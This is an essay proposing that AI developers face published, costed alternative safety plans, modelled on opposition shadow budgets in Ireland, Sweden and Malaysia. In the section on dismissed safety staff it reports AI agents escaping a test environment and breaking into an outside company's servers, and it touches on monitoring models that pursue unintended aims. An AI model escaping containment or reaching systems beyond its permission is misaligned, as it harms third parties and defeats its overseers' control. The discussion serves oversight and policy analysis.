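# Costed alternative safety plans for AI developers, on the model of shadow budgets

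## What a shadow budget is and what an AI version would be

A shadow budget is a complete, costed alternative to a government's budget that a party out of power writes and publishes. Irish politicians and newspapers call it an alternative budget. In parliaments on the British model, the main opposition party usually has a shadow cabinet, a team of senior members who each follow one minister's work and offer alternatives to it. The member who follows the finance minister normally presents the shadow budget. Like the government's budget, it sets out which taxes to raise or cut, which services to fund, and how much to borrow.

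A manifesto, the programme on which a party fights an election, is looser than a shadow budget. In a manifesto, a party can promise to end homelessness without naming a price or a year. In a shadow budget, it has to state how much the promise would cost and where the money would come from, so readers can check the arithmetic. In an election year, the shadow budget often becomes a central part of the manifesto, and a party that wins may carry much of it out.

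Some writers also use "shadow budget" to mean money that a government spends outside its official accounts, where it is not subject to normal scrutiny. The AI proposal does not draw on that meaning.

An AI version would adapt the opposition's shadow budget. Someone inside or outside an AI company would publish a priced list of safety measures before the company releases a model. Whoever later took over the decision would then have to adopt each measure or refuse it in writing.

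### The Irish alternative budgets of October 2026

Three opposition parties in Ireland published alternative budgets at the start of October 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Sinn Féin, Social Democrats and Labour to unveil alternative budgets* (2026). The finance minister, Simon Harris, was due to present the government's budget the following Tuesday.

Sinn Féin would give a million households a €500 card for groceries and other essentials, and every household €400 in energy credits, according to South East Radio's *Sinn Fein Would Hand Out €500 Grocery Card*. The cards alone have a total face value of €500 million. The party would fund the energy credits with a windfall tax on energy companies' profits. In total, it proposed 21 tax measures worth €4.7 billion, Finnerty (2026) reports in *Sinn Féin would "blow up" Ireland's finances, claims Geoghegan*. These included a 3% "solidarity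 tax" and a €600 charge on additional properties, according to the Irish Times' *Opposition’s alternative budgets propose windfall taxes and €400 energy credits* (2026).

The Social Democrats also offered a €400 energy credit, but only to households on low and middle incomes. *Fianna Fáil and Fine Gael "squandering" budget surplus says O'Callaghan* (Finnerty, 2026) lists the taxes they proposed alongside it, including a 2% tax on people with assets over €5 million and a tripling of the levy on banks. Two parties therefore used the same headline figure for measures with quite different costs, and a voter who read only the slogans could not tell that the costs differed.

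The layout of these documents reflects the requirement that their figures add up. Labour's *Alternative Budget 2026* (2025) has eight policy chapters, from the cost of living to health and disability, and ends with a "Budget Balance Sheet".

A shadow budget can add up and still exceed the government's total. For that same budget year the government had planned a package of €9.4 billion, and the Central Bank and two economic institutes had warned that even this might overheat the economy. The Anglo-Celt's *Sinn Féin defends size of alternative budget* reported that Sinn Féin proposed €13.4 billion and defended the amount. The parliament's own budget office later reviewed the opposition's proposals for the year. According to The Irish Times' account of that review, *Opposition’s Budget 2026 proposals would have triggered larger income gains for households* (2026), the parties had paired higher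 spending with tax packages that raised money overall. An economist may still think such a plan unwise, but can see how much money the disagreement is about.

The arithmetic can also be wrong. Department of Finance officials' costing of an earlier Sinn Féin alternative budget differed from the party's own by at least €250 million, according to Business Post's *€250m gap in Sinn Féin’s alternative budget uncovered*. That is a little under 4% of a €6.8 billion package. Gov.ie's *Political Party Costings 2026* describes the routine that exposes such gaps in Ireland, in which two government departments cost parties' proposals in confidence before each budget and publish the results afterwards. The departments could not check a list of aspirations this way, because it would contain no figures.

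The Irish parties are not guaranteed a reply. James Geoghegan, a member of parliament for the governing party Fine Gael, attacked the Sinn Féin document on the day of its launch. According to Finnerty's report, he objected to €7 billion of extra capital investment and to spending €5 billion above the government's limits, though both figures come from a political rival. He chose which parts to attack, and no rule obliged the government to respond to the rest.

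Sinn Féin can accept that, because it may win an election and put its own figures into effect. Murphy (2025), a professor with a blog, published a similar British document, *The Alternative Budget 2025*, with chapters on tax, housing, care and savings, but has no such prospect. Most people who might write an alternative plan for an AI company are in the same position as Murphy.

### What AI developers have in place

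A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program, analyse images and carry out long tasks with little help. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the best known. Before each release, the company decides how long to test the model, which safeguards to add and what to leave undone. These choices are effectively budget decisions because they use money, staff time, computing power and calendar time.

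A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. These risks include help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the loss of human control over an AI system. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), 12 companies published or updated a framework in 2025. Most of this risk management is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into law.

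An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated safety measure if a model reaches a stated capability. For example, a developer might promise that if a model can give a beginner real help in making a biological weapon, the company will hold the model back until certain filters and security measures are working. Because the promise is conditional, a company can commit early without paying for safeguards that a weaker model does not need.

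Much depends on how the company words the condition. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. A promise would have covered those cases only if it took effect on unresolved doubt rather than on proof of the danger. Testing has also become less reliable because models more often distinguish a test from real use, so a developer may miss a capability that should have triggered the promise.

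### The proposal in four parts

An alternative safety plan is a published list of safety measures, each with a cost, offered in place of what a developer currently intends to do. The proposal has four parts:

1. **A named author.** A person, team or organisation signs the plan and answers for its figures.
2. **Costed measures.** Each measure carries a costing: an estimate of what it takes in money, computing power, staff and delay, with the assumptions stated.
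3. **Publication before a release.** The plan appears while the developer can still act on it, and before anyone knows how the release will turn out.
4. **A successor's duty to adopt or reject.** Whoever takes over the decision must accept or reject each measure in writing, with reasons, by a deadline.

Suppose a plan proposes delaying a release by three weeks so that two outside groups can test how well the model breaks into computer systems. The author estimates the cost as three weeks of lost sales, four engineers to support the testers, and a stated amount of computing time. The company releases the model on schedule instead. A new chief executive arrives the next spring and has sixty days to say whether the company will delay its next model for the same testing and, if not, why.

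The first three parts follow the shadow budget closely. The fourth, the duty to respond, has no counterpart in Irish practice, where the author of the plan hopes to take office. An outside critic will almost never end up running the company, and an internal safety team seldom will, so the duty to respond has to substitute for that prospect. It is a weak substitute in one respect, because a party that wins an election wants to carry out its own plan, whereas a new chief executive may regard someone else's as a nuisance. But people who have just arrived did not make the earlier decision, so they have less reason to defend it.

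### Four kinds of successor

A successor is whoever takes over the decision. The word covers four situations that differ a good deal in practice.

New company leaders are the clearest case. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the company had two interim chiefs within a week before Altman returned. Under the proposal, each of them in turn would have inherited any open plan, which suggests that the deadline for an answer should give a new leader time to settle in.

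*An acquirer* takes over the company. Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014 and, as a parent company with other products and shareholders, gained the final say over it. An acquirer can read a plan before the purchase and count the cost of its measures as part of the price.

*The team behind the next model* is probably the most common successor and the easiest to overlook, because nobody takes up a new post when one group finishes a model and another starts on the next. A measure that the first group rejected for lack of time may be feasible for a group with eight months ahead of it.

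*A new government* decides what the law requires of developers, though it does not run them. When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government. A government that accepted a measure from a plan would make it a rule, most likely for every developer at once, so it would need different cost estimates from those a single company needs.

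### To read, to answer, to carry out

The proposal's requirement that a successor "adopt or reject" a plan is weaker than it may sound. An obligation towards a plan can have three levels of strength.

Under a duty to read, the successor confirms that they have received and considered the plan. This duty is easy to meet, but the confirmation is almost no evidence that the successor thought about the plan, since they could sign it without doing so.

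Under a duty to answer, the successor must accept or reject each measure in writing, with reasons, by a deadline. A successor can reject every measure and still comply in full, but cannot stay silent. If a company rejects outside testing because it says its own tests are enough, and those tests then miss something, there is a dated record of its reason.

A duty to carry out the plan would bind the successor whether or not the plan seemed right. This would give control over part of the company's work to an author who bears none of the cost. It would also tie later models to measures designed for an earlier one, and because the field moves quickly, some of those measures would be useless by the time they took effect.

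The proposal would impose a duty to answer. Acceptance creates a further problem, because a measure that a successor has accepted is a promise, which may need backing before anyone can rely on it.

### What is missing today

Developers' safety frameworks already have some features of a shadow budget. Each has a named author, the developer, and is usually public before a given model comes out. But in a framework the developer describes its own intentions, as a finance minister does on budget day, and there is no equivalent of the opposition's alternative budget.

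If-then commitments come closest to the individual lines of an alternative safety plan, since each ties a definite measure to a definite condition, but they usually don't include costs either. This also makes an alternative harder to write. Irish opposition parties start from a figure that the government publishes months ahead, such as the €9.4 billion package for 2026. Outsiders have no comparable baseline for AI, because a safety framework does not set out what the developer would do and spend without the alternative plan.

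The largest gap is that, where a framework is voluntary, new leaders can rewrite it without having to respond line by line to anyone who had proposed something better.

No developer is known to run all four parts together. An earlier writer may have proposed the same combination, and it has no strong claim to be new, since it combines things that parties, civil servants and companies already do separately. Without a trial of the whole scheme, the evidence has to come from settings where the individual parts exist. Some of that evidence will apply poorly to AI developers. For example, Ireland's opposition knows months in advance roughly when the budget will come, while an outside critic of an AI company may learn of a release on the day.

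## What happens to shadow budgets when power changes hands

An opposition party can reasonably hope to put its shadow budget into effect only if parties that reach office do much of what they wrote down beforehand. Many voters doubt that they do. The evidence suggests that parties keep more of their promises than these voters think, but most of it concerns single promises in manifestos, and the few cases in which a whole plan can be followed into office are less clear.

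### How often parties keep their promises

*The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017) followed over 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. Researchers read each manifesto and counted a statement as a pledge only if it committed the party to something checkable, such as cutting the basic rate of tax to 15% rather than respecting families. They then searched laws, decrees and budget data to decide whether the party had fulfilled each pledge fully, partly or not at all.

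In an earlier manuscript of the study, which used 18,743 pledges, Thomson and colleagues also tested how often the researchers scoring pledges agreed with each other. Nine researchers marked up the same part of a Canadian manifesto, and on average any two of them agreed on 74% of the pledges. When seven researchers judged whether parties had kept 40 pledges, agreement was 93%. They agreed less on what a party had promised than on whether it had kept its promises, and anyone drafting a plan that a successor must answer line by line could face the same problem.

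In the manuscript's data, parties that entered government fulfilled 59% of their pledges at least in part (5,044 of 8,547). Parties that governed alone did much better than parties that shared power. British governing parties, which all ruled alone with a majority, fulfilled 86%. Sweden's Social Democrats, who ruled alone without a majority, fulfilled 87%, while a four-party Swedish coalition fulfilled 68%. In countries such as Austria and Italry, where coalitions are normal, governing parties typically fulfil only half, according to The Conversation's *Do politicians break their promises once in government* (2019). Parties that stayed in opposition generally do worse, though perhaps not as badly as one would expect. In Germany, 45% of their pledges were fulfilled at least in part.

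Thomson and colleagues then allowed for economic growth, the government's lifespan and other differences. The odds of fulfilment (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were 66% lower in a majority coalition than under a single party with a majority. A pledge with an 80% chance under the single party would have about a 58% chance in the coalition. Inside coalitions, the prime minister's party was likelier than its partners to see its pledges fulfilled, and the odds nearly doubled for a pledge that another governing party had also made. Controlling the relevant ministry did not detectably improve a party's odds, probably because coalition partners settle policy together. Pledges were also likelier to be fulfilled when the economy grew and when the government lasted longer.

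"Governing party" in this research means any party that held office after the election. Some had already been in office and wrote their manifestos with civil servants on hand. Only the parties that came in from opposition are comparable to a party that writes a shadow budget. Among these, parties that had governed before had odds of keeping a promise about a quarter lower than incumbents did, a difference that could be chance. Parties that had never governed had roughly half the odds of incumbents. Thomson and colleagues suggest that such parties may make promises that are hard to keep because they don't expect to have to deliver them. An outside critic who writes a safety plan for an AI company is in much the same position.

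Germany's 45% also needs careful interpretation, because the opposition parties didn't carry out any of the pledges themselves. Some pledges were fulfilled because the winners had promised the same thing or because any government would have done it. In other cases the government may have adopted a popular idea. A critic who published a safety plan and later found nearly half of it in place could easily claim too much credit. An honest count would exclude measures already in the developer's baseline.

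### Why a promise is not a budget

Pledge counts are only indirect evidence about whole budgets. They usually give every pledge the same weight. The Conversation describes a count of the British Conservatives' 2017 manifesto in which the fulfilment rate fell from 69% to 48% once the researcher weighted the pledges by how much voters cared about them. For example, the government had made maps of school buildings available to parents but had missed its target for net migration. The unweighted score also depends on the counting rules. Volunteers at the Policy Tracker project, who also counted vaguer statements, rated the same manifesto 29% fulfilled and 55% in progress.

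The lines of a shadow budget also depend on each other. Suppose a party promises €1 billion for housing and a €1 billion wealth tax to pay for it, then builds the houses and drops the tax. A pledge study would count one of the two pledges as kept, but the budget would be €1 billion short. Thomson and colleagues' main comparison also groups "partly" and "fully" fulfilled pledges together, so half a promised tax cut counts as much as a whole one. A government can therefore score highly and still borrow far more than it planned to in opposition.

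Plans that people in power write for themselves seem to be carried out more fully than manifestos. Bertelsmann Stiftung (2018), a German foundation, found 188 checkable promises in the agreement that Germany's governing parties signed in 2013. The coalition carried out 64% of them fully and another 15% in part. The agreement is not directly comparable with a manifesto, but a plausible reason for the higher rate is that the parties had already bargained and dropped the promises their partners would refuse.

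### Sweden: governing on the opposition's budget

Sweden offers more direct evidence, because its parliament can adopt an opposition party's budget and leave the government in office to run it. Members choose between complete budgets, so they can't combine the generous services of one with the low taxes of another. By custom, a party whose own budget has lost abstains in later rounds, so the largest remaining bloc can win without a majority.

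After Sweden's election of September 2014, Stefan Löfven formed a minority government of Social Democrats and Greens with 138 of the 349 seats. On 3 December the Sweden Democrats, a far-right party with 49 seats, broke the custom of abstaining once their own budget had lost. They voted for the budget of the four centre-right opposition parties, which passed by 182 votes to 153. Löfven announced a new election, but called it off after a deal with the centre-right and began 2015 governing with the opposition's budget.

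Sweden's parliament adopted an opposition budget again in 2018, when three months of talks after an election had produced no government. Löfven's caretaker cabinet submitted a deliberately neutral budget, but on 12 December parliament voted 153 to 140 for a joint budget from the Moderates and the Christian Democrats. Löfven returned as prime minister in January and inherited the opposition's budget. It cut income tax and funding for the public employment service, which within weeks gave notice to about 4,500 staff.

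On 24 November 2021, Sweden's parliament approved Magdalena Andersson, a Social Democrat, as prime minister and a few hours later adopted a budget from the opposition Moderates, Christian Democrats and Sweden Democrats, by 154 votes to 143. The Greens left her coalition because they refused to govern on a budget that the far right had helped to write. Andersson resigned the same day, returned five days later at the head of a one-party government, and governed on the opposition's budget. That budget redirected only a little over 20 billion of the 74 billion kronor that her party had wanted to spend on new measures.

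An inherited budget of this kind does not stay unchanged for long. A Swedish government can propose changes to parliament in its April spring bill and its September budget bill, and at other times for special reasons. Parliament normally votes on the spring changes in June, so a budget passed in December can stay largely unchanged for about half a year. In spring 2015 Löfven used the first regular opportunity to start removing a payroll-tax discount for young workers, and the first step took effect on 1 August. But changes also need votes in parliament. In 2019 Löfven depended on two centre-right parties to stay in power, and the inherited income-tax cuts survived.

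### Sweden in December 2026

The centre-left bloc won 176 seats in the election of 13 September 2026, one more than it needed for a majority, as Teige (2026), in *Sweden’s Parliament Keeps Kristersson in Power*, reports. It still failed to form a government, and the Centre Party left the bloc to join a coalition under Ulf Kristersson, the Moderate leader and outgoing prime minister. On 30 November 127 members voted for him and 158 against. That was enough, because a Swedish nominee fails only if at least 175 members vote no. The party-by-party record in Sveriges riksdag's *Ulf Kristersson (M) godkändes som statsminister* (2026) gives the strength of each side:

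| Group | Seats |
|---|---|
| Kristersson's coalition: Moderates 70, Centre 25, Christian Democrats 22, Liberals 19 | 136 |
| Left-of-centre opposition: Social Democrats 99, Left 30, Greens 22 | 151 |
| Sweden Democrats, outside both | 62 |

There were four competing budgets. The caretaker cabinet had submitted one in November that mostly repeated the previous year's, as the rules require (Säfvelin, 2026, *Det här innebär övergångsbudgeten för 2027*). Spending on defence and prison places went ahead, while culture, the environment and vocational colleges received less. The three opposition parties on the left wrote a second budget, and the Sweden Democrats had a third. The Moderates, Christian Democrats and Liberals had prepared a fourth together before the Centre Party changed sides. Julia Lindvall, a political reporter at the broadcaster SVT, judged that this last budget was less thorough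 than a normal one but contained proposals the Sweden Democrats ought to like (Lindgren, 2026, *Politikreporter*).

The Sweden Democrats still rejected the coalition's budget. Their economic spokesman, Henrik Vinge, said it was not a serious state budget, according to Haglund (2026), in *SD nobbar borgerliga partiernas budget*. The party planned to vote for its own budget, which Vinge expected to lose, and then for the caretaker budget, as B.T. reports in *Sverigedemokraterna vil ikke stemme for borgerligt budgetforslag* (2026). If it had followed custom and abstained after losing, the left-of-centre opposition's 151 votes would have beaten the coalition's 136. Kristersson's parties therefore had to back the caretaker budget as well or risk governing on their opponents' plan.

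*Swedish PM faces budget setback as far right calls the shots* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Kristersson had given up his preferred budget by 8 December, the day before the vote. The coalition and the Sweden Democrats together had 198 votes for the caretaker budget. Seven Centre Party members had voted against Kristersson as prime minister and two had abstained, but even without those nine, the caretaker budget would still have had 189 votes, a clear majority.

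So the new prime minister was about to start with a budget that deliberately contained no election promises. Vinge suggested that the government come back early in the new year with a better proposal, which would also need votes from his party or the Social Democrats. All three of the Swedish one-party governments behind the 87% figure had agreements with other parties in parliament, but Kristersson told reporters that he had none with either the Social Democrats or the Sweden Democrats.

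The earlier Swedish votes come closest to proving that a costed plan can constrain an unwilling successor. They worked because a body above the government adopted the plan and the law made the result binding. In an AI company, that body would be the board or a parent company. A critic who only publishes a plan has no votes or legal force behind it, and even in Sweden the effect on new policy could wear off within months.

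### One Malaysian plan, line by line

In Malaysia, an opposition coalition won office after publishing a shadow budget. On 21 October 2015, two days before the government's budget, Pakatan Harapan published an alternative for 2016, with revenue of 208 billion ringgit (RM), spending of RM238 billion and a deficit of about 2.5% of national income. In May 2018 it won the general election, the first that the governing coalition had lost since independence. Pakatan Harapan governed until it broke apart in February 2020.

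| Proposal for 2016 | What happened in office, 2018–2020 |
|---|---|
| Keep the goods and services tax in law but set it at zero | The government set the rate to zero from 1 June 2018 and brought in a narrower sales and service tax in September |
| Save RM30 billion by ending waste and corruption, to replace the lost tax | It cut the cost of some large projects, but the 2018 deficit reached 3.7% of national income |
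| Reduce the annual dividend from Petronas, the state oil company, to RM20 billion | It took RM54 billion in 2019, including a one-off RM30 billion |
| Introduce a capital gains tax and an inheritance tax | It introduced neither, but raised an existing tax on gains from property |
| Prosecute wrongdoers at 1MDB, a scandal-hit state investment company | Prosecutors charged the former prime minister, Najib Razak, within two months |
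| Stop one person from being both prime minister and finance minister | It gave the posts to two people |
| Move money from the Kuala Lumpur–Singapore high-speed railway to railways in Sabah and Sarawak | It postponed the high-speed line and did not build the other network |
| Make cash handouts conditional on work and school attendance | It renamed the handouts and did not add the conditions |
| Extend the central bank governor's term by two years | The governor had retired in 2016 |

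The government kept a respectable number of its promises, but it did not follow the shadow budget as a balanced plan. It carried out the popular tax cut without introducing the new taxes that were meant to help balance it. On the oil dividend it did the reverse of what it had planned, for a reason the opposition could hardly have costed in 2015. The new ministers said that their predecessors had left about RM37 billion in unpaid tax refunds, and they used the special dividend to help pay them. An opposition works from published accounts and finds out what they left out when it takes office. Anyone who prices safety measures from outside an AI company will have the same difficulty.

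It is also hard to say how much of this came from the 2016 plan. The coalition wrote further alternative budgets and then a new manifesto, which promised to abolish the goods and services tax within 100 days. Mahathir Mohamad, who became prime minister in 2018, still belonged to the ruling party when the 2016 plan came out and had no part in it. The tax proposal became government policy because the coalition kept repeating it. Some of the proposals that the government did carry out proved fragile. When Pakatan Harapan's leader, Anwar Ibrahim, became prime minister in 2022, he took the finance ministry himself.

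### *Mandate for Leadership*, a plan by outsiders

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research organisation in Washington that does not run for office, published *Mandate for Leadership* in January 1981. The book contained some 2,000 recommendations for Ronald Reagan's new administration, arranged by government department, in about 1,100 pages. Heritage had already given the material to Reagan's transition team. It later said the administration had adopted or started on about 60% of the recommendations within a year.

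That figure is the author's assessment of its own success, and "started on" is a generous test. Heritage counted in a similar way in 2018, when it said Donald Trump had embraced 64% of the 334 recommendations in its 2016 edition. A think tank that raises money on its influence benefits from reporting a high number.

In April 2023, Heritage published an edition for a president taking office in 2025. It was part of Project 2025, which also trained possible officials and kept a database of them. Trump disowned the project during his campaign. Outsiders did more of the counting for this edition. After Trump returned to office, CNN compared 53 executive orders and actions from his first week with the book and found that 36 of them, or 68%, echoed its proposals. The volunteers who run the Project 2025 Tracker listed over 300 objectives from the book and judged that the government had met roughly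 half of them by the end of 2025.

CNN's percentage is the share of the government's actions that match something in the book, and a 900-page book will match many actions. The volunteers' percentage is the share of the book that became policy, which is the better measure of whether a plan succeeded. It may also be too high, because critics of Project 2025 have reasons to overstate its influence. Neither percentage separates what the book caused from what Trump would have done anyway. Many of the book's contributors had served in his first administration, and some chapters set out work they had begun there.

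Some contributors to *Mandate for Leadership* were later appointed to posts where they could act on their proposals themselves, without needing a written reply from anyone. Russell Vought, who wrote the chapter on the president's executive office, became budget director. Brendan Carr, who wrote the chapter on the Federal Communications Commission, became its chairman.

Most of the recommendations in *Mandate for Leadership* have no cost estimates, so it is not a shadow budget. Yet presidents' staff have drawn on it more heavily than most governments draw on any outsider's costed plan. This is a difficulty for the AI proposal, because although careful costing may make a plan easier to check and harder to dismiss, there is little sign here that it makes a sympathetic reader more likely to use the plan.

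### When a successor uses a prepared plan

Control over the decision is the best-supported condition. Its effect shows up across thousands of pledges, and Kristersson's position in December 2026 shows how little a title helps without that control. A new chief executive who needs a parent company's approval to delay any release is more like a coalition partner than a British prime minister. That person's promise to adopt a safety measure is therefore less reliable, and it would make sense to ask the parent company for an answer too.

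Whether the authors get the jobs probably matters almost as much, though the evidence is thinner. It comes mainly from Heritage, a single organisation dealing with an unusually receptive president, and from the poor record of parties that had never governed. Members of a company's own safety team are more likely than outside critics to get jobs close to the decision-making, and they know more about the real costs.

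Measures that several parties already want are more likely to be adopted, so an author can get a high adoption rate by proposing what the developer was about to do anyway. It is more useful to count the measures a successor adopted that were not in the baseline. A plan with a 20% adoption rate could have changed more by that count than one with a 60% rate.

Plans also go out of date. Malaysia's central bank governor had left two years before the coalition took power, and AI safety measures are likely to become outdated even sooner. A plan needs new versions, as the coalition's did. It also needs a decision soon after the successor arrives in which somebody can use it. If the newcomers cannot agree on a plan in time, last year's arrangements will most likely continue, as in Sweden.

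## Choosing who writes the alternative plan

The comparison with a shadow budget is weakest on the question of who writes the plan. A party that promises to cut one tax and raise another may have to do both within a year, in front of the voters who heard the promise. A critic who tells an AI company to delay a release by three weeks will not have to explain the lost sales to shareholders or persuade impatient engineers to stay, and so can ask for too much without facing the consequences. This objection applies to nearly everyone who might write an alternative safety plan.

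But the prospect of office disciplines parties less than the objection implies. It did not make newcomers to government as reliable as incumbents, and it did not prevent the gap in Sinn Féin's costing. Wanting to win also distorts a plan. Sinn Féin had a good electoral reason to offer its grocery card, an incentive that a critic of an AI company would not have because the critic does not need votes.

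### Substitutes for the prospect of office

An author's record could help readers decide whether to trust a plan. If the same organisation writes plans for several releases, readers can compare its estimates with what the measures actually cost, and stop trusting it if the estimates are always wrong in the same direction. This can't help with an author's first plan, so it doesn't work if each author writes only one.

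Fixing the total resources the plan can use would also help. As in a shadow budget, the author could be required to say what the company should give up for each measure. If the plan took 5% of the company's computing power for safety tests, the author would have to name the training run or product that would lose it. The author still wouldn't bear the loss, but could no longer ask for everything.

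The author could also offer to do the work. Several contributors to *Mandate for Leadership* later ran the agencies they had written about, and a critic might likewise promise to spend six months at the company running the tests if a successor accepts them. That would deter some careless proposals, but it would also attract authors who want a job there and soften their criticism to get one.

These substitutes can make the author more careful with the figures, but none makes the author share the loss if a competitor overtakes the company during a delay. That is a good reason to let the successor reject any measure and to require only a written answer.

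### The developer's management

Managers know the baseline better than anyone because they decide it, and they could carry out any alternative they wrote. They could publish an option they had considered and rejected, such as six more weeks of testing, along with the revenue they expected to lose, and nobody at the company could punish them for it.

However, managers who have already chosen a release date will be tempted to publish a weak alternative, or overstate the cost of a good one, so that their own choice looks sensible. The company's lawyers will probably object to an honest alternative because, if the model later causes harm, a claimant could show a court that the company had priced the missing safeguard and declined to pay for it.

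The nearest thing to a management plan is *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in April 2025. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Shah and colleagues describe four sources of severe harm and concentrate on two, which are people misusing a model and models pursuing aims their developers did not intend. They propose to counter misuse by testing for dangerous capabilities, restricting access and protecting the model from theft. To address unintended aims, they would use AI to help people judge a model's work during training, then monitor the model in case the training has failed.

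The paper is mainly for researchers and other developers, and is a good guide to what a technical safety programme might contain. But it has no budget or delivery dates, and it does not make any executive responsible for a measure. It also describes an approach that the company already favours, so it isn't an alternative plan. Managers can change a plan they wrote themselves, as Anthropic's did in February 2026 when they dropped the company's unilateral commitment to pause.

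### Staff and directors who disagree

Safety staff know which tests the company cut short or skipped and roughly how long it would take to complete them. But a team that studies one kind of risk will tend to want more money for it, and employees who own shares may hesitate to propose a long delay. The larger problem is that the company can fire safety staff.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety staff shows how hard it can be for outsiders to judge such a case. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI and that Mikita Balesni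 also worked on the investigation. By 1 October, OpenAI had dismissed both of them and Jasmine Wang, who managed programmes for the safety team.

They published a four-page letter on 8 October. They denied leaking concerns to the news site The Information about whether OpenAI could monitor its Astra model, and denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They urged OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor its models and keep its promise to let outside auditors work inside the company. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify giving auditors less access. A month earlier, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) had raised reports that OpenAI might have limited the independent audit.

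Korbak said OpenAI had told him, orally, that it dismissed him because of how he communicated with METR, which he said was his job. Wang said the company had accused her of opening an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that he believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety above its near-term interests.

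OpenAI rejects this. In a public statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the company said that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI also denied abandoning its safety commitment, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

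The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has not published the findings of its investigation, and the three have an obvious interest in being believed. None of them lost a job over an alternative safety plan, so the case is only indirect evidence of what would happen to someone who wrote one.

An employee who prices a safety measure has to use confidential information. To estimate the cost of three weeks of outside testing, for example, the employee needs the release calendar, the number of engineers available and the computing time each test takes. Publishing an estimate based on these figures could be grounds for dismissal under an ordinary confidentiality policy, whatever the company thought of the plan. Employees would therefore need written permission in advance, listing the figures they could use.

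An earlier case at OpenAI came close to this. In April 2024, Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that the company had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning. Aschenbrenner later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the alleged leak was a document about future safety and security measures, which he had shared with three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. OpenAI said that the concerns he had raised internally did not lead to his departure.

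In June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter warning that the companies had strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. OpenAI replied that it had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). That September, William Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI, told a US Senate hearing that insiders needed a clear point of contact and legal protection (Saunders, 2024). Whoever writes an alternative plan needs more than a safe way to report a problem, because the plan has to become public and somebody has to defend its figures.

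Anonymity would protect staff, but the proposal requires a named author. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a channel for dissent by technical staff in a possible government-run AI project. A surrogate would represent the dissenter, and the project would have to resolve the dispute as well as record it. In a company, a director or an outside organisation could act as the surrogate and sign the plan without naming the staff member. This would give limited protection in a small team, where colleagues may guess the source from the numbers.

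Directors are in a better position to write a plan openly, because they can demand information from management and the chief executive cannot simply dismiss them. But they can still lose their seats. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the OpenAI directors who voted to remove Sam Altman, lost theirs when he returned. The board had said that Altman was not consistently candid with it, but it had no public alternative to offer the staff, most of whom threatened to leave. A costed plan might not have saved those directors, but it would have given employees something to compare with Altman's return.

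### Outside critics

A company cannot fire an outside critic, though it can refuse to cooperate. Outside critics can also propose measures that no employee would, including stopping the work. But they know much less about the company's costs, and their donors may have interests of their own. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the largest funders of AI safety work, both invested in Anthropic. A group that takes their money and writes a plan for one of Anthropic's competitors should disclose the connection on the first page.

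The fullest outside plan is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 and usually called Plan A. The group is a small team of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. In their scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI down, and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group calls the scenario a recommendation rather than a prediction.

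Kokotajlo explained its four principles in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The two countries would ban the very rapid progress that could follow once AI systems automate AI research. Developers would publish how they train their models, but customers' conversations would stay private. Several companies in several countries would reach similar capabilities, so that no single project got far ahead. If the deal broke down, each side could destroy the computing capacity the other had built since signing, so there would be less to gain from breaking the deal.

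The main sacrifice in Plan A is a delay of about ten years in reaching superintelligence, which allows time to make it safe. The financial cost is smaller. Kokotajlo estimates that the first hardware for checking compliance would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of a new data centre. The group gives something like Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if it does. Few shadow finance ministers would publish such odds for their own budget, but an author who does not need votes can be more candid.

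Scher, Abecassis and colleagues ask for much more in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a likely cause of human extinction. Their draft would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval above 10²². They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Owners of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. In 2025, 16 of these chips cost about $500,000.

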